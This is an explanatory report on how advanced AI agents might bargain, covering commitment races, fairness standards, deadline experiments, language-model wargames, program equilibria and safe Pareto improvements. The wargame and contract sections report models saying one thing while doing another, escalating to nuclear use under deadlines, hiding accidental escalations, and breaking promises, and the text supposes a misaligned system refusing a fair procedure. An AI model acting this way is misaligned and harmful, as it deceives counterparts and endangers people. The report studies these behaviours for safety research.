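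The best bargaining method depends on the other party, so competition may not make capable agents converge as it does for many technical problems, where some methods work better than others. A system that has mostly dealt with conciliatory partners may have learned to make bold demands, while an equally capable one with stubborn partners may have learned caution. An agent confident that others will give way also has a reason to make its choice less like theirs.

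DiGiovanni argues that even very capable agents with reliable commitments have no guaranteed way to avoid a clash, though he says a clash is not inevitable.

### Why AI bargainers might not reach an equilibrium

Standard game theory predicts that rational agents will play a Nash equilibrium. Like Chicken, the 60–40 game has two equilibria in which one side demands 60 and the other gives way by demanding 40. In a third, each side randomly demands 60 a quarter of the time and 40 otherwise, so they fight in only one game out of 16. If both sides always demand 60, they are not in equilibrium, because either could gain 30 by switching to 40.

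DiGiovanni thinks it is a mistake to assume that AI systems would reach an equilibrium. To reach one, each would need fairly accurate beliefs about the other's program, and the range of possible programs is huge. Each also has a reason not to improve its beliefs before committing. If A learns enough about B to give the best response, it may end up in the equilibrium where it gets 40. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for predicting equilibrium that explicitly accounts for this incentive.

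DiGiovanni's point is strong for a first major confrontation but weaker for systems that deal with each other constantly under similar conditions, because rational agents would learn from each other's past behaviour. Economists have formal results in which such learning leads to equilibrium. If A and B played the 60–40 game every day, each would soon discover that its estimate of 0.2 was far too low. But a dispute over control of a major technology may have no close precedent. B's earlier choices depended on what it believed about other agents at the time, and those beliefs have probably changed since. Most of its earlier disputes may also have involved much lower stakes, or taken place where someone could enforce the rules.

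Another reply is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by examining its own reasoning. DiGiovanni finds it more plausible that rational agents fall into several clusters, and that similarity alone allows accurate predictions only within a cluster. Two copies of the same model would presumably be in the same cluster, but systems from rival developers might not be.

He also rejects the claim that behaviour fits the equilibrium model, because people often depart from it even in simple games. Such departures can make conflict less likely, though, and conflict can also happen in equilibrium. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes a 2008 model in which attempts to commit sometimes fail. In its only equilibrium, both players try to commit to claiming everything. If each attempt succeeded 60% of the time, they would end up with incompatible commitments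 36% of the time.

DiGiovanni proposes treating each agent as an individual deciding under uncertainty, and asking what it might plausibly believe about the others. This approach is more realistic but gives vaguer predictions. Whether the 60–40 game ends in a fight depends on whether the two estimates are above or below 0.25, and nobody knows what future AI systems would estimate.

### Agents that don't update

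Some people expect updateless decision theory to solve the problem. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its original beliefs, even after it learns more about its situation. Supposedly, it has no need to rush into a commitment, because it can later do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have committed to.

DiGiovanni agrees that this might prevent careless commitments, provided an agent can reason this way at the critical moment and convince others that it does. For example, an agent could still change its mind if it was ready to fight for one standard of fairness only because it had never thought of another.

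But an updateless agent also ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position, including the other side's demand. Suppose A starts with an estimate of 0.2 and then learns that B has committed to 60. An ordinary agent would lower its demand to 40 and gain 30. An updateless A sticks to 60, because a known policy of giving way would have encouraged B to make the high demand. If B is updateless too, both are again choosing blindly, based on their initial beliefs.

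Updatelessness can even become part of the race. Kokotajlo compares it to making a large number of commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to adopt it as soon as possible, while their beliefs are still poor. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* argues that people should want AI agents to keep updating at least until they are smarter and know more than we do. (UDT is short for updateless decision theory.)

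### Shared standards of fairness

People often avoid incompatible demands because they have similar ideas of what is fair. Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain over €12 in 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. A proposer suggested a split, and a responder accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

In one version, responders could first commit to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A purely selfish responder should have demanded €10, but nobody did. In another version, both players committed at the same time, so they could make incompatible demands. Across the two versions, the responders' commitments averaged about €6.40, and the most common was €6, half of the €12. Responders stayed closer to half when both players could commit, and in the late rounds nearly all pairs reached agreement. They did so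 even though a €7–€5 split, which shares the gains from agreeing equally, was also a plausible standard.

This is good evidence that a shared standard can prevent clashes. But the stakes were small, the players were students at the same university, and €12 has an obvious even split. AI systems might learn similar standards from human writing, but a dispute over a successor agent's values has no obvious midpoint.

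An agent could commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. If an even split is fair in the 60–40 game, B could accept a demand for 60 slightly less than 80% of the time and otherwise fight. A would then expect slightly less than 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50, so it would gain nothing by demanding 60.

DiGiovanni points out that B's policy deters A only if A takes it into account. B didn't base its policy on A's because it didn't want to be exploited, and A may have been equally careful. If A has already committed to 60 because it expects most agents to comply, B's policy leads to a fight a little over 20% of the time.

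The two sides may also sincerely disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests a way to cooperate anyway. Suppose A and B get 8 each if they fail to agree. A thinks that 12 each is fair, while B thinks that A should get 11 and B 13. If A accepted B's version, others would have a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But both can safely accept a deal that gives A 10 and B 11, which is still better for each than 8. A can accept it because B gets less than the 12 that A considers fair, and B can accept it because A gets less than the 11 that B considers fair.

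In general, each agent prepares a series of fallback offers that starts from its own idea of a fair deal, with each offer worse for both sides than the last. For example, an agent might go from 100 each to 98 for itself and 99 for the other, and then to 96 and 98. If the other agent does the same, they should meet somewhere in between, unless one has a completely skewed idea of fairness. Neither gains by exaggerating what it considers fair.

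Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the proposal, suggested giving each agent the amount that the other considers fair for it, which is 11 for A and 12 for B. This wastes less, but as another commenter objected, B would then lose nothing by adopting a standard that gives A even less. The outcome could therefore depend on B's goodwill.

DiGiovanni accepts that Yudkowsky's procedure avoids conflict without rewarding greed once both sides have agreed to use it, but he worries that one side may refuse. He imagines a misaligned AI system, Clippy, that doesn't mind conflict much and is very confident that an aligned system, Friendly, would back down without the procedure. If Clippy agreed to the procedure, Friendly would no longer have to fear a disastrous fight and might demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly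 would have done if Clippy had refused, which may be harder than verifying other promises.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) was more optimistic, arguing that artificial superintelligence (ASI) agents would have plenty of time to think because the deadline comes only when they look at each other's commitments. Each would commit to a roughly fair share and to a penalty proportional to any overlap between their claims. If both claimed 51% of a pie, the penalties would leave each with 47%, so a small misjudgment would do little damage.

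A few days later, the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception and give way to any rival that had committed without knowing about the exception. The agent seems to lose nothing by doing this, because the exception rewards only rivals that it could not have influenced. But if agents reason this way, those that commit without thinking can win after all, and the race to commit may begin again.

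## What deadlines do to bargaining: experiments with people and language models

Two parties holding out for different terms can keep talking as long as delay does them little harm. Once a deadline passes, no deal is possible, so at least one of them has to concede before then or both may end up with nothing.

People often settle at the last moment, a pattern that Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) called the deadline effect. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, note that this pattern varies far less with an experiment's set-up than other features of the outcome do. It is also common outside the laboratory. In one sample of civil lawsuits, 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day itself.

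A bargainer can gain by waiting, because whoever makes the last offer can tell the other side to take it or leave it. Suppose A can settle now for 50 units out of 100, or wait until the last moment and demand 70. If the late demand has an 80% chance of success, A gets 0.8 × 70 = 56 units on average by waiting. Waiting is better for A as long as that chance is above about 71%, so A would accept up to about a 29% risk of no deal. If B is also waiting to make the last offer, the real risk may be greater than either side thinks.

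Gneezy and colleagues tested the effect of deadlines in a game where a proposer offers a responder part of a pot of 25 tokens. If the responder refuses, the proposer can either raise the offer or end the game, which leaves both with nothing. If the proposer is purely selfish, a responder with no deadline could keep refusing until the offer reached 24, but with a deadline the proposer could wait until the last second and offer a single token. The deals real players made were much less extreme. Responders who reached a deal got an average of 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. The share of games that ended without a deal rose from 13% without a deadline to about 20% with three minutes and 22% with one minute.

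*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports a larger effect on failed deals. Pairs of students played department heads who had to divide a salary budget and got nothing if they ran out of time. The share of pairs that failed to agree was 4.5% with ten minutes to bargain, 31.4% with 90 seconds, and 38.1% with 45 seconds. The hurried pairs still exchanged several offers, and their first proposals and concessions were much like those of the other pairs.

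Time pressure did the most harm when the first proposals were far apart. The students could favor an even split, which was an obvious choice, or follow the imaginary company's past practice of giving two-thirds of the budget to whoever had performed better. A short deadline may therefore make it harder to resolve the kind of disagreement about fairness that can lead to incompatible commitments.

A deadline can also help bargainers reach agreement. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) reviewed earlier experiments, most of which found that bargainers conceded more under time pressure. Alberti and colleagues (2017) found that bargainers with more time failed to agree more often because they conceded less. However, when Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) studied single take-it-or-leave-it offers, responders refused about 60% of them under time pressure but only 20% without it. The difference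 disappeared with practice, when people played repeatedly.

### Language models against the clock

In the trading games described earlier, language models rarely failed to reach a deal. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) found that a time limit can make failure more common. In the study, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that powered ChatGPT at the time, had four to six minutes to negotiate a job offer with several terms. Each message used up time as if it were spoken aloud.

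When the models learned the time limit only at the start, they closed 4% of deals. When each message also showed how many seconds were left, they closed 32%. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, they closed 98% to 100%. Offers under the time limit were about equally generous with and without the countdown, but the models were much more likely to accept them with it. A reminder to act with urgency worked better than the countdown.

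These models could find a deal but didn't adjust their behaviour as time passed, though the problem varied widely between them. The countdown raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 45% to 72%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never closed a deal with or without it. GPT-5 reasoned at such length that its negotiations averaged only about two and a half messages. Telling models to keep track of the time themselves helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest a lot but made GPT-5-mini slightly worse.

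Sehgal and colleagues didn't test people under the same conditions, so it isn't clear how unusual these failures are. Developers can probably fix many of them by giving a system a clock and enough time. When the researchers removed the simulated speaking delay, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed nearly every deal within two minutes, with or without a countdown.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how deadlines affect language models in a dispute where failing to agree could do far more damage than failing to agree on a job offer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

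On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal was the model's stated intention, but its action could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither knew the other's action when choosing its own.

The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw descriptions of the options but not the values Payne gave them for scoring. Nuclear signalling had a value of 125, a limited strike with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon 450, a threat to destroy cities 850 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

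Nine games were open-ended, with a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. The win counts below exclude the three games in which a model played itself.

| | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
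| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. In open-ended games it usually said it would show restraint and then did, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. In one deadline game, a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", so it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

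Claude's win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one, though its average action was about the same. It won two of its three deadline games against Gemini but lost all three against GPT-5.2, which had stopped holding back. In one of those losses, Claude had almost won by turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

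Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, and the other half ended well before it. The late endings resemble the last-minute agreements that people reach, except that they were violent.

### Threats and concessions

No model ever chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return their forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne writes in his summary of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), that losing models "escalated or died trying".

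The rules partly explain why the models refused to concede. A side that conceded would normally lose territory, and several scenarios included a warning that backing down would lead to disaster. A game could end in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or a win on points, but the two sides could not end it by agreeing on a division. A model could propose a ceasefire only by first halting its own military activity. The refusals are therefore weak evidence about what the models would do if they could sign an enforceable deal.

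Threats usually failed. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and opponents backed down on the next turn only 27% of the time. Otherwise they escalated or carried on as before. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and Claude made 34, with similar success rates. Opponents also de-escalated after only 4 of the 28 turns on which a model used nuclear weapons and the game continued.

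The three games in which models played themselves don't show that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, though Payne also draws this conclusion from them. Two copies of Claude found each other credible and finished their game in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. The two copies of Gemini trusted each other least and reached the nuclear level soonest, on the first turn.

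Credibility in the study also meant only that a model's past actions had matched its words. No model could bind itself to a future action, so the study can't show what would happen between AI systems that could make reliable commitments.

### Whether the deadlines were responsible

The scenarios with deadlines differed from the others in more than timing. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would mean the end of their government. The mineral contest was winner-takes-all. The open-ended scenarios were mostly about alliances and prestige. Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced. This hints that the deadline itself mattered, but the nine open-ended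 games didn't include that scenario.

The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had been spread at random across the 12 games, this would happen about 3% of the time. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't show which part of the scenarios made the difference.

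Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them through accidents. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. In two of the games, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step and an accident raised it to the top. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. These results technically support the deliberately suspicious title of a forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

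None of the models told their opponents when an escalation was accidental, even though the instructions prompted them to consider it. Their opponents took the accidental escalations to be deliberate.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran a cleaner test of how a known end point affects behavior. In each period, two AI agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. Each agent did best if it attacked alone, second best if neither attacked, third best if both attacked, and worst if it was attacked while doing nothing. All games lasted at most ten periods, but Chupilkin told only some of the agents about this limit.

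With four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, war broke out in 65% of the 80 games in which the agents weren't told the game's length, and in all 80 games in which they were. Anthropic's Sonnet never went to war without this information and always did with it. Several models explained their attacks with the reasoning game theory would predict. In the tenth and last period, there is no future cooperation to protect, so both sides should attack. If both will attack then anyway, there is nothing to protect in period nine, and so on back to the start. Consistent with this, 60 of the 80 wars in the games of known length began in the first period.

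This is good evidence that knowing when a game will end can undermine trust between language models. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma with nothing to divide, so it can't show how a deadline affects haggling over terms. When agents didn't know how long the game would last but could exchange messages, war broke out in only 42.5% of games, even though the messages weren't binding. Some agents running on GPT-5 proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance. Chupilkin didn't test whether messages would also help when both sides knew the end point.

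### Other wargames with language models

Two studies that preceded Payne's are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Newer models have also replaced the three that Payne used.

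*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, but it had a different result. AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, setting their own goals and describing their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They avoided war, and did so again when one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

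League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals cause escalation more than a model's disposition does. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goals or the free-form moves explain why their results differ from Payne's. If they are right about goals, an AI system could still escalate a real dispute, because a government that put it in charge would probably tell it to win.

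Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, think the training data are a likely cause. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat, and official statements exaggerate how willing states are to use nuclear weapons. They also argue that games between language models reveal little about how human leaders would behave. That is a fair criticism of some of the wider claims about Payne's work, but it matters less here because this report is about how AI systems would behave.

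A larger test with GPT-5.2 and seven other models found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked each model to choose a response to 76 kinds of crisis, with different countries in the leading role. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threatened to in 8% to 22%. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use by only about four percentage points.

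Jensen and colleagues asked single questions with no deadline and no opponent who could respond, so their results don't contradict Payne's. But they do raise doubts about drawing conclusions from single games. When a model answered the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Some of Payne's games might therefore have ended differently if he had run them again.

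Fixed menus may also hide a willingness to compromise. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all the listed options and suggest their own. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) concludes from the deadline games that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough. GPT-5.2's results support this, despite the study's weaknesses. A developer who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought the model far more cautious than it proved to be under a deadline.

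### Why a capability race is different from a deadline

A deadline applies to both sides at the same moment, but a capability race may have no fixed date, and delay can hurt one side while helping the other.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and have 30 days to agree. If each would get 25 without a deal, and they split the gains from agreeing evenly, each gets 50 whether they settle on the first day or the last. Now suppose there is no deadline but B is growing faster, so that over 30 days A's outside option falls from 40 to 10 while B's rises from 10 to 40. The gain from a deal is still 50, but splitting it evenly leaves A with 65 units at the start and only 35 after 30 days, so A wants to settle at once and B would rather stall.

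Payne's power-transition scenarios, in which a rising power challenges a declining one, are the closest of his games to a race. These games were all open-ended. According to Payne, models in every one reasoned about acting before the balance of power shifted, though their instructions encouraged this by including a warning that the opportunity might not come again. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in these games and lost all three it played against other models. Its sudden aggression in the deadline games is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in a race. Neither side grew stronger during the power-transition games, so they didn't test how models respond to a real shift in power.

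A race can still create a deadline for one side. If A learns that B will finish training a much stronger system in 20 days, and expects that it couldn't resist B afterward, those 20 days are its last chance to act, much as the final turn was for GPT-5.2. B has no such reason to hurry. But unlike the models in Payne's games, the two sides could move the date. If B paused its training for a month and A could verify this, they would have another month to reach a deal.

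## Conditional commitments and fallback agreements

An AI system that can bind itself to a demand may also be able to make a conditional commitment, which depends on what the other side has committed to. Two systems can use such commitments to cooperate where ordinary promises would fail, and to settle in advance what happens if their demands clash, so that a bargaining failure does less damage.

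### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Normally, both defect and get 2.

Now suppose A and B each submit a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing a move. Tennenholtz introduced this model in 2004 and used the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs that are best responses to each other. In the best-known example, each program cooperates if the other is identical to it and defects otherwise, so each side gets 3. If B submitted anything else, A's program would defect and B would get at most 2, so B has no reason to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this rule to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

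The rule breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect against it, although the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Systems from rival developers would almost never have identical code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes sturdier programs, which cooperate if they find a proof that the other side will cooperate, and otherwise defect. Two of these can cooperate even if their code differs in trivial ways. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because A can't get more than 2 with any program if B's program always defects.

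*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies conditional commitments in all kinds of two-player games. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards everyone else. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer, whichever kind the other hires, so both can hire flexible lawyers and settle amicably.

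Commitments that depend on each other can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both adverts. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the wording of the other commitment, rather than on the resulting price or action.

They prove that, with a rich enough set of commitments to choose from, any achievable pair of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could secure against the other's harshest strategy. Either player can still play the original game without committing to anything. The theorem on conditional disclosure described earlier is a counterpart for agents with secrets.

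In both cases, the players still have to settle on the same equilibrium. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, two players can each fight or give up. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if both give up, neither gets anything. With conditional commitments, they can hold a fair lottery to decide who fights and who gives up, which gives each an average of 5. But a lottery that A wins 80% of the time is also an equilibrium, giving A an average of 8 and B an average of 2, and so is one that B wins 80% of the time. If A commits to accept only the lottery that favours A, and B commits to accept only the one that favours B, they both fight and get 2 each.

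### Contracts between language models

Language models can already negotiate simple conditional commitments if something else enforces them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour, but one player starts with no blue chips and the other with no red ones. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it scores nothing.

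In the main version, players can promise to pay for each other's future moves but can break those promises. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Both players could finish alone on 20 boards, only the stronger player could on 40, and neither could on 20.

Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B, the smaller of two Qwen models. Both players reached the goal in 60% of games.

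Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into code listing who would pay for which squares. The game made these payments automatically, and a player that couldn't pay scored zero. With this type of contract, the average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

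Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract on those boards, with both players finishing only 46% of the time. A judge model read the whole negotiation on each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move. The agreements covered about as many squares as the coded contracts did, but often slightly too few to reach the goal. The players then proposed fewer than half as many further trades, apparently because they thought the contract already covered everything they needed.

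The gains from coded contracts were also uneven. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. A stronger AI system might therefore have little reason to help build the means of enforcing contracts. In another version, players agreed to hand over points at the end of the game. On the unequal boards, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one side.

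These results are encouraging about what even fairly weak models can do with contracts, but the hardest part, enforcement, was built into the game. It enforced every coded contract perfectly, whereas two powerful AI systems might have no higher authority to enforce theirs. The models were also no longer the best available, and all except GPT-4.1 played each board only once under each type of contract.

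### Making a failed negotiation less harmful

Instead of trying to make two sides agree, a safe Pareto improvement reduces what they lose if they don't. It is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies. (Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries that want the same oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An unarmed country is easy to invade, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each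 gets 1.

The countries can instead each tell their commission not to raise an army if the other country does the same. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash of unarmed demands as being as bad as a war, and perhaps enforce this by cutting their pay. The commissions face the same rewards and penalties as before, so they should demand the desert exactly as often. But when both demand it, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3, and no other result changes.

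The countries don't have to estimate how likely their commissions are to clash. Suppose each country optimistically expects to get 1.5 on average. The desert is worth only 2 in total, so no fixed deal can give both countries that much, but both still gain from making a clash harmless.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The second assumption would fail if the commissions secretly cared about the real consequences, because they would have less to fear from a clash and might make bolder demands. With AI representatives, each side would therefore have to check what the other's representative really wants.

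### Simulated wars and surrogate goals

The war simulator described at the start can serve the same purpose. The two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but commit to use the simulator if talks fail. Neither has to accept the other's idea of a fair deal.

A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that threats target something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares the new goal to a honeypot.

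Suppose B demands 20 units from A and threatens to destroy one of A's data centres, though B would lose 10 units by doing so. A gives way half the time, so the threat is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 units to B on average. A then builds a successor that also cares about an empty warehouse, which B would lose only 9 units by destroying. The successor gives way to threats against the warehouse as often as A did to threats against the data centre. Threatening the warehouse is therefore worth 5.5 units to B, so B switches targets. If the successor refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses an empty building instead of a data centre.

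The successor must not become easier or harder to threaten overall. If it cared too little about the warehouse, B would go back to threatening the data centre, and if it cared too much, B could extract more than before. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as a key obstacle, because one side or the other will usually not know exactly how attractive each target is. B also has to believe that the successor cares about the warehouse.

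### Falling back from a doomsday device

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example that needs no new goals. A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor agent. Each submits a program to a central server without seeing the other's. A's program demands a 50% share for A's values, whatever happens. B's program demands 80% for B's values and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B's program sets off the device.

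A and B could each have submitted a renegotiation program, which keeps the original demand but adds a fallback. A's program would still demand 50% and B's 80%. If the demands clash and the other program also renegotiates, each program proposes that both sides try to take over without using doomsday devices. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, each acts exactly as the original would have. Here the demands clash but the fallback proposals match, so the two sides compete for control without using the devices.

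For example, suppose the device would leave both sides with nothing. If they fight without it, each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, but the fight destroys half the prize. The fallback is then worth 25 to each side, compared with 50 from an even split. But neither side has to lower its demand to get the 25, and B would still get its 80% from an opponent willing to accept that.

If only one side adds the fallback, B still sets off the device. Both sides also have to propose the same fallback. If A proposed a simulated war and B proposed a real one without the device, their programs would return to the original demands.

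### A guaranteed minimum

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) examine when agents would choose a fallback out of self-interest and how good that fallback would be. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent is willing to use a program that guarantees each side at least what it would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for it.

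In the 60–40 game described earlier, the efficient outcomes give A and B 50 each, or give one 60 and the other 40. Each side's guaranteed minimum is therefore 40, the same as it would get by giving way completely. If both demand 60, each gets at least 40 instead of the 10 it would get from a fight. They could get an average of 40 each from a lottery with a 75% chance of an even split and a 25% chance of a fight.

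The proof relies on programs that offer a set of fallbacks instead of a single one. Suppose the demands clash. A's program will accept any result that gives B exactly 40 and A between 40 and 60, and B's program makes the same offer with the roles reversed. The only result in both sets is 40 each, so the programs choose that. If B's program would also accept 60 for A and 40 for B, they can settle on that instead. A's offer therefore protects A from a fight without giving up the chance of its best result.

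A doesn't offer an even split as a fallback because a B that would have accepted 40 could then leave that result out of its own set and get 50 at A's expense. Yudkowsky's bargaining procedure, discussed earlier, avoids rewarding greed in a similar way. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that their assumptions can't guarantee more than this minimum in bargaining problems of this kind.

The minimum that the theorem guarantees can be very low. If some efficient outcome gives B everything, A is guaranteed only what it would get from total surrender. This still rules out mutual annihilation if both sides would rather surrender than be annihilated.

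### What the guarantee assumes

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the agents choose their programs independently and submit them at the same time. If A could announce its program first, it might influence B's choice, which would change both sides' incentives. In unpublished work, DiGiovanni and others at the Center on Long-Term Risk have found that the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous moves, but they still need to check this more precisely.

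The agents must also be able to read each other's programs well enough to see what the other would have done in different circumstances. Otherwise, A couldn't tell whether B had raised its demand because A offered a fallback. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might make this verification easier, because the other side might only have to verify the change of goal.

The most debatable assumption is that A is certain B won't punish it for offering a fallback, for example by demanding more or by leaving out fallbacks that A likes. The argument for this is that A can withdraw the fallback from anyone who bargains harder against agents that offer one. B would then lose the fallback by being tougher, so it would have no reason to be.

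That argument has two weak points. First, B may base how hard it bargains on a crude fact about A, such as whether A uses fallbacks at all, because B fears that looking at the details would let A exploit it. Second, the published program offers the minimum to any opponent that renegotiates, even one that has become more aggressive. DiGiovanni accepts that this invites exploitation and that the program needs reworking. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but he has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

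Even with these assumptions, the proof shows only that an agent expects to do no worse by adding the fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents break ties in favour of renegotiating. But an agent that is sure its demand will succeed could leave the fallback out if writing the program takes a little effort, or if the agent has a small fear that the code contains a mistake.

### Why a party might refuse

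A fallback can make both sides worse off if it changes what they demand. Suppose B's program demands 60 from anyone who offers a fallback and 40 from everyone else, while A's program demands 40. If A offers no fallback, they split the units evenly and A gets 50. If A offers a fallback, it gets only 40, so A should not offer one.

A would have less to fear if B's bargaining satisfied participation independence, meaning that B makes the same demands whether or not A takes part in the fallback agreement. Joining then leaves a party in no weaker a position than refusing. In the model with simultaneous commitments, basic renegotiation programs have this property automatically, because B chooses its program without seeing A's and the program makes the same demand either way.

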